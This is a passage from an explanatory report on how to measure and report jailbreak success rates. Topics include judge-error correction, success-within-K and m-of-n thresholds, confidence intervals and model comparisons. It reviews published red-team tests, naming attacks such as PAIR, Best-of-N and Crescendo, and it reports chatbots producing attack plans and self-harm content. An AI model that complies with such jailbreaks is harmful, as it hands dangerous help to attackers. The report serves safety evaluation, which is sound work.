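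For the two systems in the example, the correction gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) and (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), both 50%. If the tester had measured the judge's errors only on the first system and used them for both, the second system's corrected rate would have been (46 − 30) ÷ 60, or 27%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 46%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this shortcut can reverse a comparison. On one set of exam questions, it gave a confident result in favor of the less accurate of two models.

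The accuracy of the correction also depends on the estimates of TPR and FPR. Suppose people label 100 answers as harmless and the judge flagged two of them. The estimated FPR is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. If the measured success rate is 5% and the TPR is 90%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.3%. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the human labels and the main test.

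### Why the correction fails for success within K

The TPR and FPR describe the judge's errors on single answers, whereas a request counts as a success within K if the judge flags any of its K answers. Suppose 90 of 100 requests never succeed, and each of the other ten succeeds on 10% of attempts. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the tester makes 50 attempts at each request.

| | True | Measured | After the one-attempt correction |
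|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | 1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Success within 50 | 10% | 45% | 50% |

The correction works for the per-attempt rate but increases the error in the rate of success within 50 attempts. It uses a false alarm rate of 1% for unbroken requests, but over 50 attempts 39.5% of them (1 − 0.99^50) have at least one false alarm. The chance of correctly counting a broken request also depends on how many harmful answers it has, rising from 90% with one to more than 99% with several.

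Using these request-level error rates in the formula would recover the true 10%. However, the rates depend on how often each breakable request succeeds and whether the judge's mistakes cluster on certain requests, and the tester doesn't know either of these in a real test.

It is often simpler to have people read the flagged answers to each request until they find a real jailbreak or have read them all. In a test with 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers produces at most about 320 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. Checking by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't find jailbreaks that the judge missed, so people should also read a sample of the answers it didn't flag.

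### Setting up the judging

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack, which requires human labels for each. The labelers shouldn't know which model or attack produced an answer, in case that influences them. They should see random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers. People read 100 of the flagged ones and confirm 40, then read 200 of the others and find one jailbreak. The estimated number of jailbreaks is

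$$500\times 0.4 + 9{,}500\times 0.005 \approx 248$$

or 2.5% of all answers, half the rate that the judge reported. Almost a fifth of that estimate rests on a single answer, so the tester should have people read more of the unflagged ones.

Some attacks use a judge while they run, to choose the next prompt or decide when to stop. A different judge should produce the final score, because an attack that searches for high scores may find harmless answers that the first judge wrongly flags. A false alarm can also end the search when a few more attempts would have produced a harmful answer. Continuing after the first flagged answer avoids this.

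Testers should store every answer, including those the judge rejected, along with the judge's version, instructions, raw scores and threshold. Other researchers can then apply a better judge to the same answers without repeating the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.

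## Setting the number of successes that counts as compromised

A tester can also reduce false alarms by counting a request as compromised only after several successes. Requiring more successes can also discard more real jailbreaks.

### From one success to all of them

The loosest rule requires only one success in n attempts, which is the same as success within K with K equal to n. The strictest requires all n attempts to succeed, and rules in between require at least m successes.

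If each attempt has the same chance p of success and none affects another, the chance of meeting the threshold is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ of } n)=\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly k successes. For p = 20% and n = 5, there are ten ways to place three successes among five attempts. Each has a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8², so the chance of exactly three successes is 5.1%. Four successes add 0.6% and five add 0.03%, so the chance of at least three is 5.8%.

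| Chance of success per attempt | Any of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

Requiring at least three successes in five attempts mostly separates requests that succeed more than half the time from those that succeed less often. If all five attempts must succeed, two-thirds of requests with an 80% success rate would not count as compromised.

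These figures describe one request. The result for a test set also depends on how the successes are spread among the requests. In each of the invented test sets below, 20% of attempts succeed on average.

| Chance of success per attempt | Any of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every request | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 40% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 46% | 16% | 0.5% |
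| 80% for a quarter of the requests, 0% for the rest | 25% | 24% | 8% |
| 100% for a fifth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Concentrating the successes on fewer requests lowers the "any" rate and raises the "all" rate. If the two rates are close, the chatbot nearly always answers a few requests, whereas a wide gap means it occasionally answers many. Publishing both rates therefore gives readers more information than publishing either one.

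A tester with M stored attempts at a request, c of them successful, can estimate the result for any smaller rule by extending the counting method for success within K:

$$\sum_{k=m}^{n}\frac{\binom{c}{k}\binom{M-c}{n-k}}{\binom{M}{n}}$$

In the invented log of ten requests, this gives 44% for any success in three attempts, 17% for at least two successes and 11% for all three. The calculation requires a complete log. Under "at least three of five", a tester could save money by stopping after three failures, because the request can no longer qualify. But the tester would then miss any success on the fourth or fifth attempt and couldn't calculate the "any" rate.

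### Reasons to require repetition

The first reason to require more than one success is that the judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If it does so 2% of the time, then given ten harmless answers it will wrongly flag at least one 18% of the time, at least two 1.6% of the time, and at least three less than 0.1% of the time.

A fixed threshold protects less against false alarms as the number of attempts grows. Over 100 harmless answers, the same judge raises at least three false alarms 32% of the time, and the threshold has to rise to seven to bring the chance of reaching it through false alarms alone below 1%. If a request really succeeds on 1% of attempts, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting the answer, but the request would reach a threshold of seven only about 3% of the time, even if the judge caught every real jailbreak.

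A threshold doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every attempt, because the request will then pass even the "all" rule.

Requiring repeated successes also helps show whether an attacker can rely on a prompt. Many successful prompts are unreliable. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had produced a harmful answer in their Best-of-N attack and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the share of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet, and averaged 29% over six models. If every prompt had a 29% chance of success on each attempt, only about 15% would succeed at least three times in five new attempts.

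At temperature 0 the average was slightly higher, at 33%, but the prompts tended to work either almost always or almost never. The threshold matters much less in that case, because a prompt that succeeds once will probably succeed again.

Repetition also makes a finding easier for others to confirm. If a prompt works on 20% of attempts, a developer who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success, and may conclude that the report was wrong. The developer would need 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. If the report gives a count, such as "4 successes in 20 new conversations", instead of only stating that the prompt passed a threshold, the developer can estimate how many attempts to make.

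The success that led the tester to a prompt should not count toward the threshold. Suppose the threshold is two successes in three attempts, and a tester tries 100 prompts once each. Each prompt has a 5% chance of working, and about five work. If the tester counts that first success and makes two more attempts with each of the five, each has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold. If the tester makes three new attempts instead, the chance is 0.7%.

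### When one answer is enough

Requiring several successes understates the risk from some harmful answers, which only need to appear once. Someone who obtains working instructions for a weapon can save them and use them even if the chatbot refuses the next four times. For such a request, a threshold of "at least three of five" would put the risk at 5.8%, when the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 67%.

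Nguyen and colleagues suggest, based on their repeated requests to Llama 2, that safety training may only make harmful answers less likely, without ruling them out. They conclude that a safety guarantee should account for the cumulative chance of failure over many interactions.

The objection is weaker when the attacker can't tell which answers are correct, since they may want several to compare. Even then, the answers may agree because the model makes the same mistake every time.

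The right rule therefore depends on the purpose of the test.

| Purpose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Estimate the danger from someone who needs one harmful answer | Any success within the number of attempts that person could make, with people checking the flagged answers |
| Find out whether a prompt is dependable enough to share or build into a program | At least m of n new attempts with the same prompt |
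| Check whether a developer has fixed a weakness | Any success, since one is enough to show that the fix is incomplete |
| Find requests that the chatbot has almost no protection against | All n attempts |

For the first purpose, checking the flagged answers by hand is better than raising the threshold, because it keeps the rare real successes. A threshold makes more sense when there are too many flagged answers to read, or when the goal is to measure dependability.

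If testers publish the number of successes for each request, readers can apply their own threshold.

### Why thresholds need resets

The binomial formula also assumes a reset between attempts, because without one, a success can make the next success more likely. For example, an attempt might have a 20% chance of success at the start of a conversation or after a failure, but a 90% chance after a success.

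| Rule | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five | 67% | 67% |
| At least three of five | 5.8% | 41% |
| All five | 0.03% | 13% |

The "any" rate doesn't change, because one success satisfies the rule and nothing is different until the first success. The other two rates rise steeply, although the first success is no easier to get.

Carry-over can also lower the result. If the developer suspended the account in response to the first success, no request could reach three successes out of five.

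The tester also has to decide whether to repeat the same prompt in each new conversation or use a new one generated by the attack each time. Repeating the prompt measures how reliably that prompt works, while generating new ones measures how reliably the attack works. An attack can be reliable even if no single prompt is. Best-of-N, for example, succeeded on most requests even though its successful prompts often failed when repeated.

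### Repeating the verdict instead of the attack

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose a strict version of the "all" rule in *The Great Pretender*. Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), is the product of k verdicts, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

$$\text{CAS}(k)=r_1\times r_2\times\dots\times r_k$$

A prompt counts only if all k verdicts are "harmful", because one harmless verdict makes the product zero. The success rate is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1.

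The study covered four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models from Meta, Google and IBM, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two sizes of the Llama Guard 3 filter served as judges. In all 11 combinations examined, raising the requirement from one harmful verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The largest fall was for Best-of-N on the 70-billion-parameter model with the larger judge. The attacks stayed in the same order, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

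The researchers attribute the entire fall in success rate, which was up to 30 points, to randomness in the judge. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, every combination had the same success rate with ten required verdicts as with one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the prompts themselves were unreliable, although the abstract suggests this by presenting the fall as the result of requiring a prompt "to succeed on more than one attempt".

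The flat result also suggests that the judge was reassessing the same answers. The method description is ambiguous because it mentions both repeated verdicts on a fixed answer and new answers to a fixed prompt. But if the models had written ten new answers at their usual temperature of 0.5, some prompts would almost certainly have produced both refusals and harmful answers, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have given mixed verdicts.

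An example in the paper shows how a judge alone could cause the decline. Of ten answers, seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, and each borderline answer has a 50% chance of a harmful verdict each time it is judged. With one verdict per answer, the success rate averages 85%. Requiring ten harmful verdicts per answer eliminates nearly all the borderline answers and lowers the rate to about 70%. This 15-point drop is within the range that Monteuuis and colleagues observed, and it occurs without any change in the chatbot's behavior.

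Requiring ten unanimous verdicts is also a poor way to correct for a noisy judge. If a judge flags a particular harmful answer 90% of the time, it will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A threshold of at least six out of ten would count that answer as harmful 99.8% of the time, and would almost never do so for a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags 10% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes the random variation with less computation.

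The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the judge's temperature affects the success rate. According to the list of contributions in the introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the success rate by up to 54 points for a single verdict. According to the results, the success rate fell by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop for Crescendo, from 86% to 32% when ten verdicts had to agree. The second account is more plausible, since more random verdicts are less likely to be unanimous.

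The test set was also small. The researchers mention a set of ten prompts when discussing the differences between runs, and in a set that size one changed result moves the rate by 10 points. Their formula for the margin of error uses 1,000 prompts, although they drew the test set from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests. The rate for one combination varied by 50 points between runs. The direction of the main result is hardly in doubt, because requiring more unanimous verdicts can never raise the rate, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

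A tester can also apply CAS while searching for an attack prompt, by sending each candidate to the chatbot several times with different random seeds and keeping it only if the judge flags every answer. Raising the number of required successes from one to ten increased the final success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 percentage points. This version resamples the chatbot's answers as well as the verdicts, so it comes closer to measuring whether an attacker can rely on a prompt. But it is very selective, since a prompt that works half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten attempts in a row.

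Monteuuis and colleagues also adapt SABER, the method for predicting success at large budgets, to the "all" rule. If the success rate p varies between requests, the predicted rate for k attempts is the average of p^k. The Beta distribution used earlier (α = 0.4, β = 4) gives a 41% chance of at least one success in ten attempts but only a 0.02% chance of ten successes. As k grows, the "all" rate depends increasingly on the requests for which attempts almost always succeed.

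### Rules in published tests of chatbots

Many tests of public chatbots count a chatbot as compromised after one success. Palo Alto Networks' *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* covers 17 products as they stood in November 2024. The company's researchers wrote five prompts for each of eight attack strategies and sent each prompt five times. A table gives each product a tick for every goal, such as writing malware, that at least one attempt achieved.

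The ticks are based on different numbers of attempts. With six single-turn strategies and 25 attempts for each, a product is tested with 150 single-turn attempts per goal, compared with 50 multi-turn ones. A product that fails on 1% of attempts would get a single-turn tick 78% of the time and a multi-turn tick 39% of the time.

Palo Alto Networks also publishes success rates pooled over all attempts, and these have the opposite weakness. Single-turn attacks extracted training data on only 0.4% of attempts, or about 10 out of 2,550. All the successes came from one strategy, and the researchers found only one product vulnerable to it. They tried the strategy 25 times on that product, so it apparently leaked data about 40% of the time. The pooled rate makes the problem look negligible, but the product would have counted as compromised even under a rule requiring five successes in 25 attempts.

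The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also treated one success as enough. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which common platforms produced viable attack plans. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each of the four platforms either an attack with explosives or an attack on the electrical grid, and each produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. One plan is a sensible threshold for an attack that has to happen only once. But a time limit can't be converted into a success rate without the number of attempts.

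Other testers repeat their attacks without setting a number of successes that counts as compromised. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with ten harmful goals in English and French, running each combination up to three times. A run counted as a success if any answer in the conversation scored at least 0.75 on the StrongREJECT scale. The audit pooled the runs, of which 145 of 420 (35%) succeeded.

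A threshold would have changed how some of these results look. Claude Haiku's 2% rate comes from one success in 60 runs. Under an "any of three" rule, one of its 20 combinations of goal and language would count as compromised, but under "at least two of three" none would. For one goal, Gemini's consumer app produced dangerous self-harm content in two of six runs, with three runs in each language. That would meet "at least two of three" only if both successes were in the same language.

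Axis Intelligence's *AI Model Vulnerability Tracker 2026* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it works in at least two of three runs. The company reports running each of 312 attacks three times in fresh sessions, using APIs and, for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the consumer products as well. Under this rule, an attack that works 20% of the time would be counted as successful about 10% of the time, and one that works 80% of the time would be counted about 90% of the time.

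Axis Intelligence's results are less useful than its rule, because its figures conflict. It reports that 71% of attacks succeeded against at least one model, which means 29% succeeded against none, but its severity table lists only 24 of the 312 attacks (8%) as failing to reproduce.

Some thresholds count different requests instead of repeated attempts at the same one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots in late 2025. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports a total of 720 responses over 18 scenarios. According to ASIS, the headline finding was that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. A chatbot could exceed that threshold by always helping in ten scenarios and never in the other eight, or by helping slightly more than half the time in all of them. A chatbot that helped in 49% of responses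 would not be among the eight, although a user who asked twice would often get help.

OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons use an "all" rule across requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got all ten test questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answers could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. OpenAI (2026) has since made the program permanent, added GPT-5.6 and raised the main prize to $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success.

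Cutting the number of questions from ten to five makes the standard easier to meet. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of success on each question, its chance of getting every question answered is 11% with ten questions and 33% with five. Contestants can also retry, so even a prompt with a 20% chance per question would have about an even chance of getting all five answered at least once in 2,200 complete tries. The rule is therefore a better test of whether one prompt works on many questions than of whether it works every time.

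FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

### A threshold on the quality of an answer

0DIN pays bounties to people who find jailbreaks, and its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* describes how it decides whether an answer is good enough to submit. The framework has five standard tests. Four cover drugs and chemical and biological weapons, and the answer must score at least 70% for containing the required technical content. The fifth asks for text from the opening chapter of a *Harry Potter* book, and at least 80% of the answer must overlap with the original.

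The 70% threshold here applies to the score of a single answer, not to the share of attempts that succeed. A prompt passes if one answer scores 75%, even if it took 100 attempts to get, but fails if all its answers score 65%.

0DIN separately rates the severity of a jailbreak technique from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF score}=10\times(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.3\,RT+0.3\,FD)$$

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the technique affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, and RT is the share of subjects on which it works. FD is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. Its score is 6.95.

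The formula has no term for how often a technique works. If one success is enough to count a model as affected, a technique that works on every attempt and one that works on one attempt in 50 could both score 6.95. In Axis Intelligence's severity index, by contrast, reproducibility accounts for up to three of the ten points. Leaving it out is reasonable if a single answer is enough to cause harm, but developers then can't use the score to estimate how often users will run into the problem.

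## How many requests and attempts a reliable figure needs

No matter how a tester counts successes, a second test with different requests would give a somewhat different rate. The likely size of that difference depends more on the number of different requests tested than on the total number of attempts.

### Why 50 attempts are not 50 observations

In the invented log, five attempts at each of ten requests gave a per-attempt rate of 24%. Each attempt took place in a new conversation, so none affected another. But request A succeeded all five times, so the tester would learn little about forbidden requests in general from a sixth attempt at it, and more from a first attempt at an eleventh request.

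The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much attempts at the same request resemble each other. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between requests:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of success on request i and $\bar p$ is the average. If every request has the same chance, ρ is 0. If each request either always or never succeeds, ρ is 1. For K attempts at each of R requests, the earlier rule for related attempts gives an effective sample of RK divided by the design effect:

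$$\text{design effect}=1+(K-1)\rho,\qquad \text{effective sample}=\frac{RK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

With five attempts per request and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 attempts give about as much information as one attempt at each of 17 different requests. With the log's ρ of about 0.43, the equivalent is about 18 requests.

Real attacks can have a ρ this high. For the Beta distribution that SABER fits, ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1). The fits that Feng and colleagues made on GPT-4.1 mini therefore imply a ρ of about 0.29 for the Augmentation attack and 0.63 for ADV-LLM. At those values, 100 attempts at one request give as much information about the per-attempt rate as about 3.4 attempts, each at a different request, with Augmentation, and 1.6 with ADV-LLM.

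### Resampling whole requests

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Treating the log's 50 attempts as independent gives an interval of 12% to 36%, which is too narrow. A better method is the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw ten requests at random from the log's ten, allowing repeats, and keep all five attempts for each request drawn.
2. Calculate the success rate for this new set.
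3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

For the log, this gives a range of about 8% to 45%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 10.2 points when calculated from the ten requests' rates. Treating the attempts as independent gives 6.0 points, which is 41% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which also resamples whole questions, cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical AI evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

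*Bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), from the job site Indeed, tests several versions of the bootstrap on simulated data with a known true rate of 70%. With 200 inputs and five runs each, resampling whole inputs gave intervals that contained the true rate 95.2% of the time. Resampling the runs within each input as well made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary. Reducing the five runs to their most common result gave intervals that never contained the true rate, because a majority of several runs is right more often than a single run. A tester who reports "at least three of five" as if it were a per-attempt rate makes the same mistake. The paper also cites earlier research in which the cluster bootstrap underestimated the uncertainty when there were few clusters, so even an interval of 8% to 45% is probably too narrow for ten requests.

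Success within K produces only one yes or no per request, so its sample size is simply the number of requests. The Wilson interval suits such a proportion. For an observed share $\hat p$ of R requests, with z = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2R}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{R}+\dfrac{z^2}{4R^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{R}}$$

The log's 60% success within five attempts has an interval of 31% to 83%. The same rate on 100 requests would have an interval of 50% to 69%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, uses Wilson intervals because the usual formula works badly near 0% and 100%. With no successes on ten requests, the usual formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 28%.

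All these intervals treat the requests as a sample from a wider population of similar requests. If only these ten requests matter, their differences in difficulty are no longer a source of error, and the interval for the log's per-attempt rate shrinks to about 15% to 33%. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy and accuracy on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Jailbreak testers usually want to draw conclusions about the wider population, which hand-picked requests may not represent, however many there are.

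### More requests or more attempts

The width of the interval for a per-attempt rate is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{RK}}$$

Adding requests can shrink the margin of error toward zero, but adding attempts per request can't shrink it below √ρ times its size with one attempt per request. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a true rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5.

| Requests | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Margin of error |
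|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | ±19 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | ±18 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.5 points |

Raising the number of attempts at the same ten requests from 50 to 500 narrows the margin of error by about one percentage point, while spreading the original 50 attempts over 50 requests narrows it by eight.

Extra attempts are still worthwhile when ρ is small or new requests are expensive to write. As a starting point, Indeed suggests three to five runs per input, which is enough to estimate ρ and decide whether more would help. In a simulation with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request were almost as good as 1,000 for estimating the Beta distribution used to predict success at larger budgets.

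Larsen recommends far fewer replies per request, at least three, or ten when they come from several temperatures, but the aim is to find the model's usual response. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply had the same label as the majority of 20 replies for 92.5% of requests, and the majority of three replies did for 95.1%. So few replies may be enough for that aim, but not for finding rare failures. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, a single refusal matches the majority and counts as correct.

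### What no successes can rule out

Suppose 60 independent attempts at a request all fail. The highest success rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is the p for which 60 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

If no jailbreak attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely at the start, 60 failures in 60 attempts give an average estimate of 1.6% and a 95% upper limit of 4.8%.

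If the success rate per try is at the 4.9% limit, an attacker with 100 tries has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. The 60 failures are consistent both with a request that never succeeds and with one that almost always succeeds within 100 tries. Showing with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of success within 100 tries is below 10% would take about 2,850 straight failures on that request.

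In Nguyen and colleagues' repetition test on Llama 2, none of the 50 requests succeeded when each got a single reply. By the same formula, that result is consistent with a per-attempt success rate of up to 5.8%. Half of those requests succeeded within 100 replies.

If the 60 failures come from five attempts at each of 12 requests, the limit for similar requests in general is higher. The tester can't estimate ρ from a log with no successes, so the cautious choice is to count each request once. With no successes on 12 requests, the limit is 22%.

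### Comparing two models

Testers should give both models the same requests, number of attempts and judge. They can then compare the models request by request, so that unusually easy requests don't favor either one. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 50 requests against model A and 15 of the same 50 against model B, the success rates are 40% and 30%.

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B |
|---|---|---|
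| **Succeeds against A** | 11 | 9 |
| **Fails against A** | 4 | 26 |

The 37 requests with the same result on both models are no evidence of which is safer. On the other 13, the attack succeeded only against A nine times and only against B four times. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these 13 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur 27% of the time. The 95% interval for A's attack success rate minus B's runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so A may even be safer.

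A ten-point gap on 50 requests cannot pass this test at the usual 5% level, however the results are arranged. The most convincing arrangement has five requests that succeed only against A and none that succeed only against B. Its p-value is 6.25%, the chance that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of requests needed to detect a gap of δ:

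$$R=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The first bracket is 7.85 for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the second, ω² is the variation between requests in the true difference between the models. The σ² terms are the random variation in each model's results on the same request, which shrinks with more attempts. In the worked case the second bracket is about 0.25, so detecting a ten-point gap takes about 196 requests.

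Repeated attempts help more when comparing two models than when measuring one, because a paired comparison, which gives both models the same requests, removes much of the variation between requests and leaves the randomness in the replies. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for two models that each score about 50% on a test of 164 programming problems. For the difference to be significant, their scores must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one that averages many answers.

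Those figures come from tests of ability, where the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Models from different companies may refuse different requests, in which case pairing helps less. In Indeed's paired comparisons of two ways of asking mathematics questions, five runs instead of one narrowed the interval by 54% for Qwen 3 8B but by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B.

Comparing many models creates false alarms. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if all eight are equally safe, a 5% test will falsely find a difference in 1.4 pairs on average. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing AI models, tests every pair and applies a stricter standard to correct for this.

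### What a single run hides

A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation present in the data. Random differences between replies largely average out over many requests, but a different system prompt or a model update can shift results on all of them at once, and more attempts under the same conditions won't reveal that shift.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 5.1% of requests changed label across five random seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the lower temperature is what the study is about. Suppose a model answers with a single word, and its chance of complying is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across requests. At temperature 0, it always complies with the requests above 50% and never with the others. Replies to the same request no longer vary, but the variance between requests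 triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and only testing more requests can reduce its effect.

System prompts can matter more than either, as the experiments with personality descriptions showed. A tester who wants a figure that applies to products in general should repeat the test under several system prompts and report each result.

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that companies hosting the same model may run it differently, sometimes in ways that make it perform worse. It tells testers to record the model version, the provider and all settings, and to run several trials per item. The guidance does not cover attempts to break safeguards, but the same precautions apply there. When comparing two models, a tester should also alternate between them instead of testing one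 in March and the other in April.

Picking an attack's best settings and reporting their score on the same requests tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose an attacker's program has 36 settings, all with a true success rate of 20%, and a tester tries each on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the best setting will score about 28% on average by luck alone. NAAIMES advises testers to tune their settings on one group of items and report results on another, which removes this bias. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. Out of 100 requests, that is only 20 to 30, too few for a precise rate, so the tester would need a larger set.

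### Publishing the results for every setting

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers publish the success rate for every setting they tried, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting stands above the average:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

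It is 0 if all settings work equally well, and close to 1 if only one setting works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

One study tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, using the HarmBench classifier as the judge. It tried nine settings of PAIR (three prompt templates, each with one, two or three rounds of revision) and 36 settings of bijection learning (every combination of six values for each of two parameters).

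| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Reporting only the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B would give a success rate of 17%, although 43% of the requests succeeded under at least one setting. Comparing attacks by their average rate instead of their best rate can also change which one looks stronger. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 averages 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%.

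One objection is that the average is irrelevant to attackers because they will use the best setting. Maple and colleagues accept that the best setting's rate is meaningful, but reply that it misses requests on which only other settings succeed. Papers that publish rates for several settings rarely show which requests each one broke, so readers can't calculate the share of requests that at least one setting broke.

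Measuring union coverage across 36 settings also means making 36 attempts at each request. Maple and colleagues give no figure for repeating the best setting 36 times, so some of the rise from 17% to 43% may come from the extra attempts alone. They also tested small models and left out the leading commercial ones because of the cost.

The VSM depends heavily on which settings researchers include. On Mistral 7B, 15 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded. Excluding them lowers the VSM from 0.80 to 0.66, and keeping only the six settings with the most effective value of one parameter lowers it to 0.19. Researchers can make an attack look erratic or dependable by choosing the range of settings. This is a reason to fix the range before the test and publish the result for each request under each setting.

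## How AI developers report jailbreak rates for their own models

Before releasing a model, AI developers try to jailbreak it and hire outside testers to do the same. They publish the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The developer chooses the requests, the attempt budget, the judge and which of the product's defenses to switch on. The choice of defenses can change the rate more than tenfold.

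Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes several kinds of test in enough detail to compare them. Its figures are for the previous version of the model, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Which defenses are switched on

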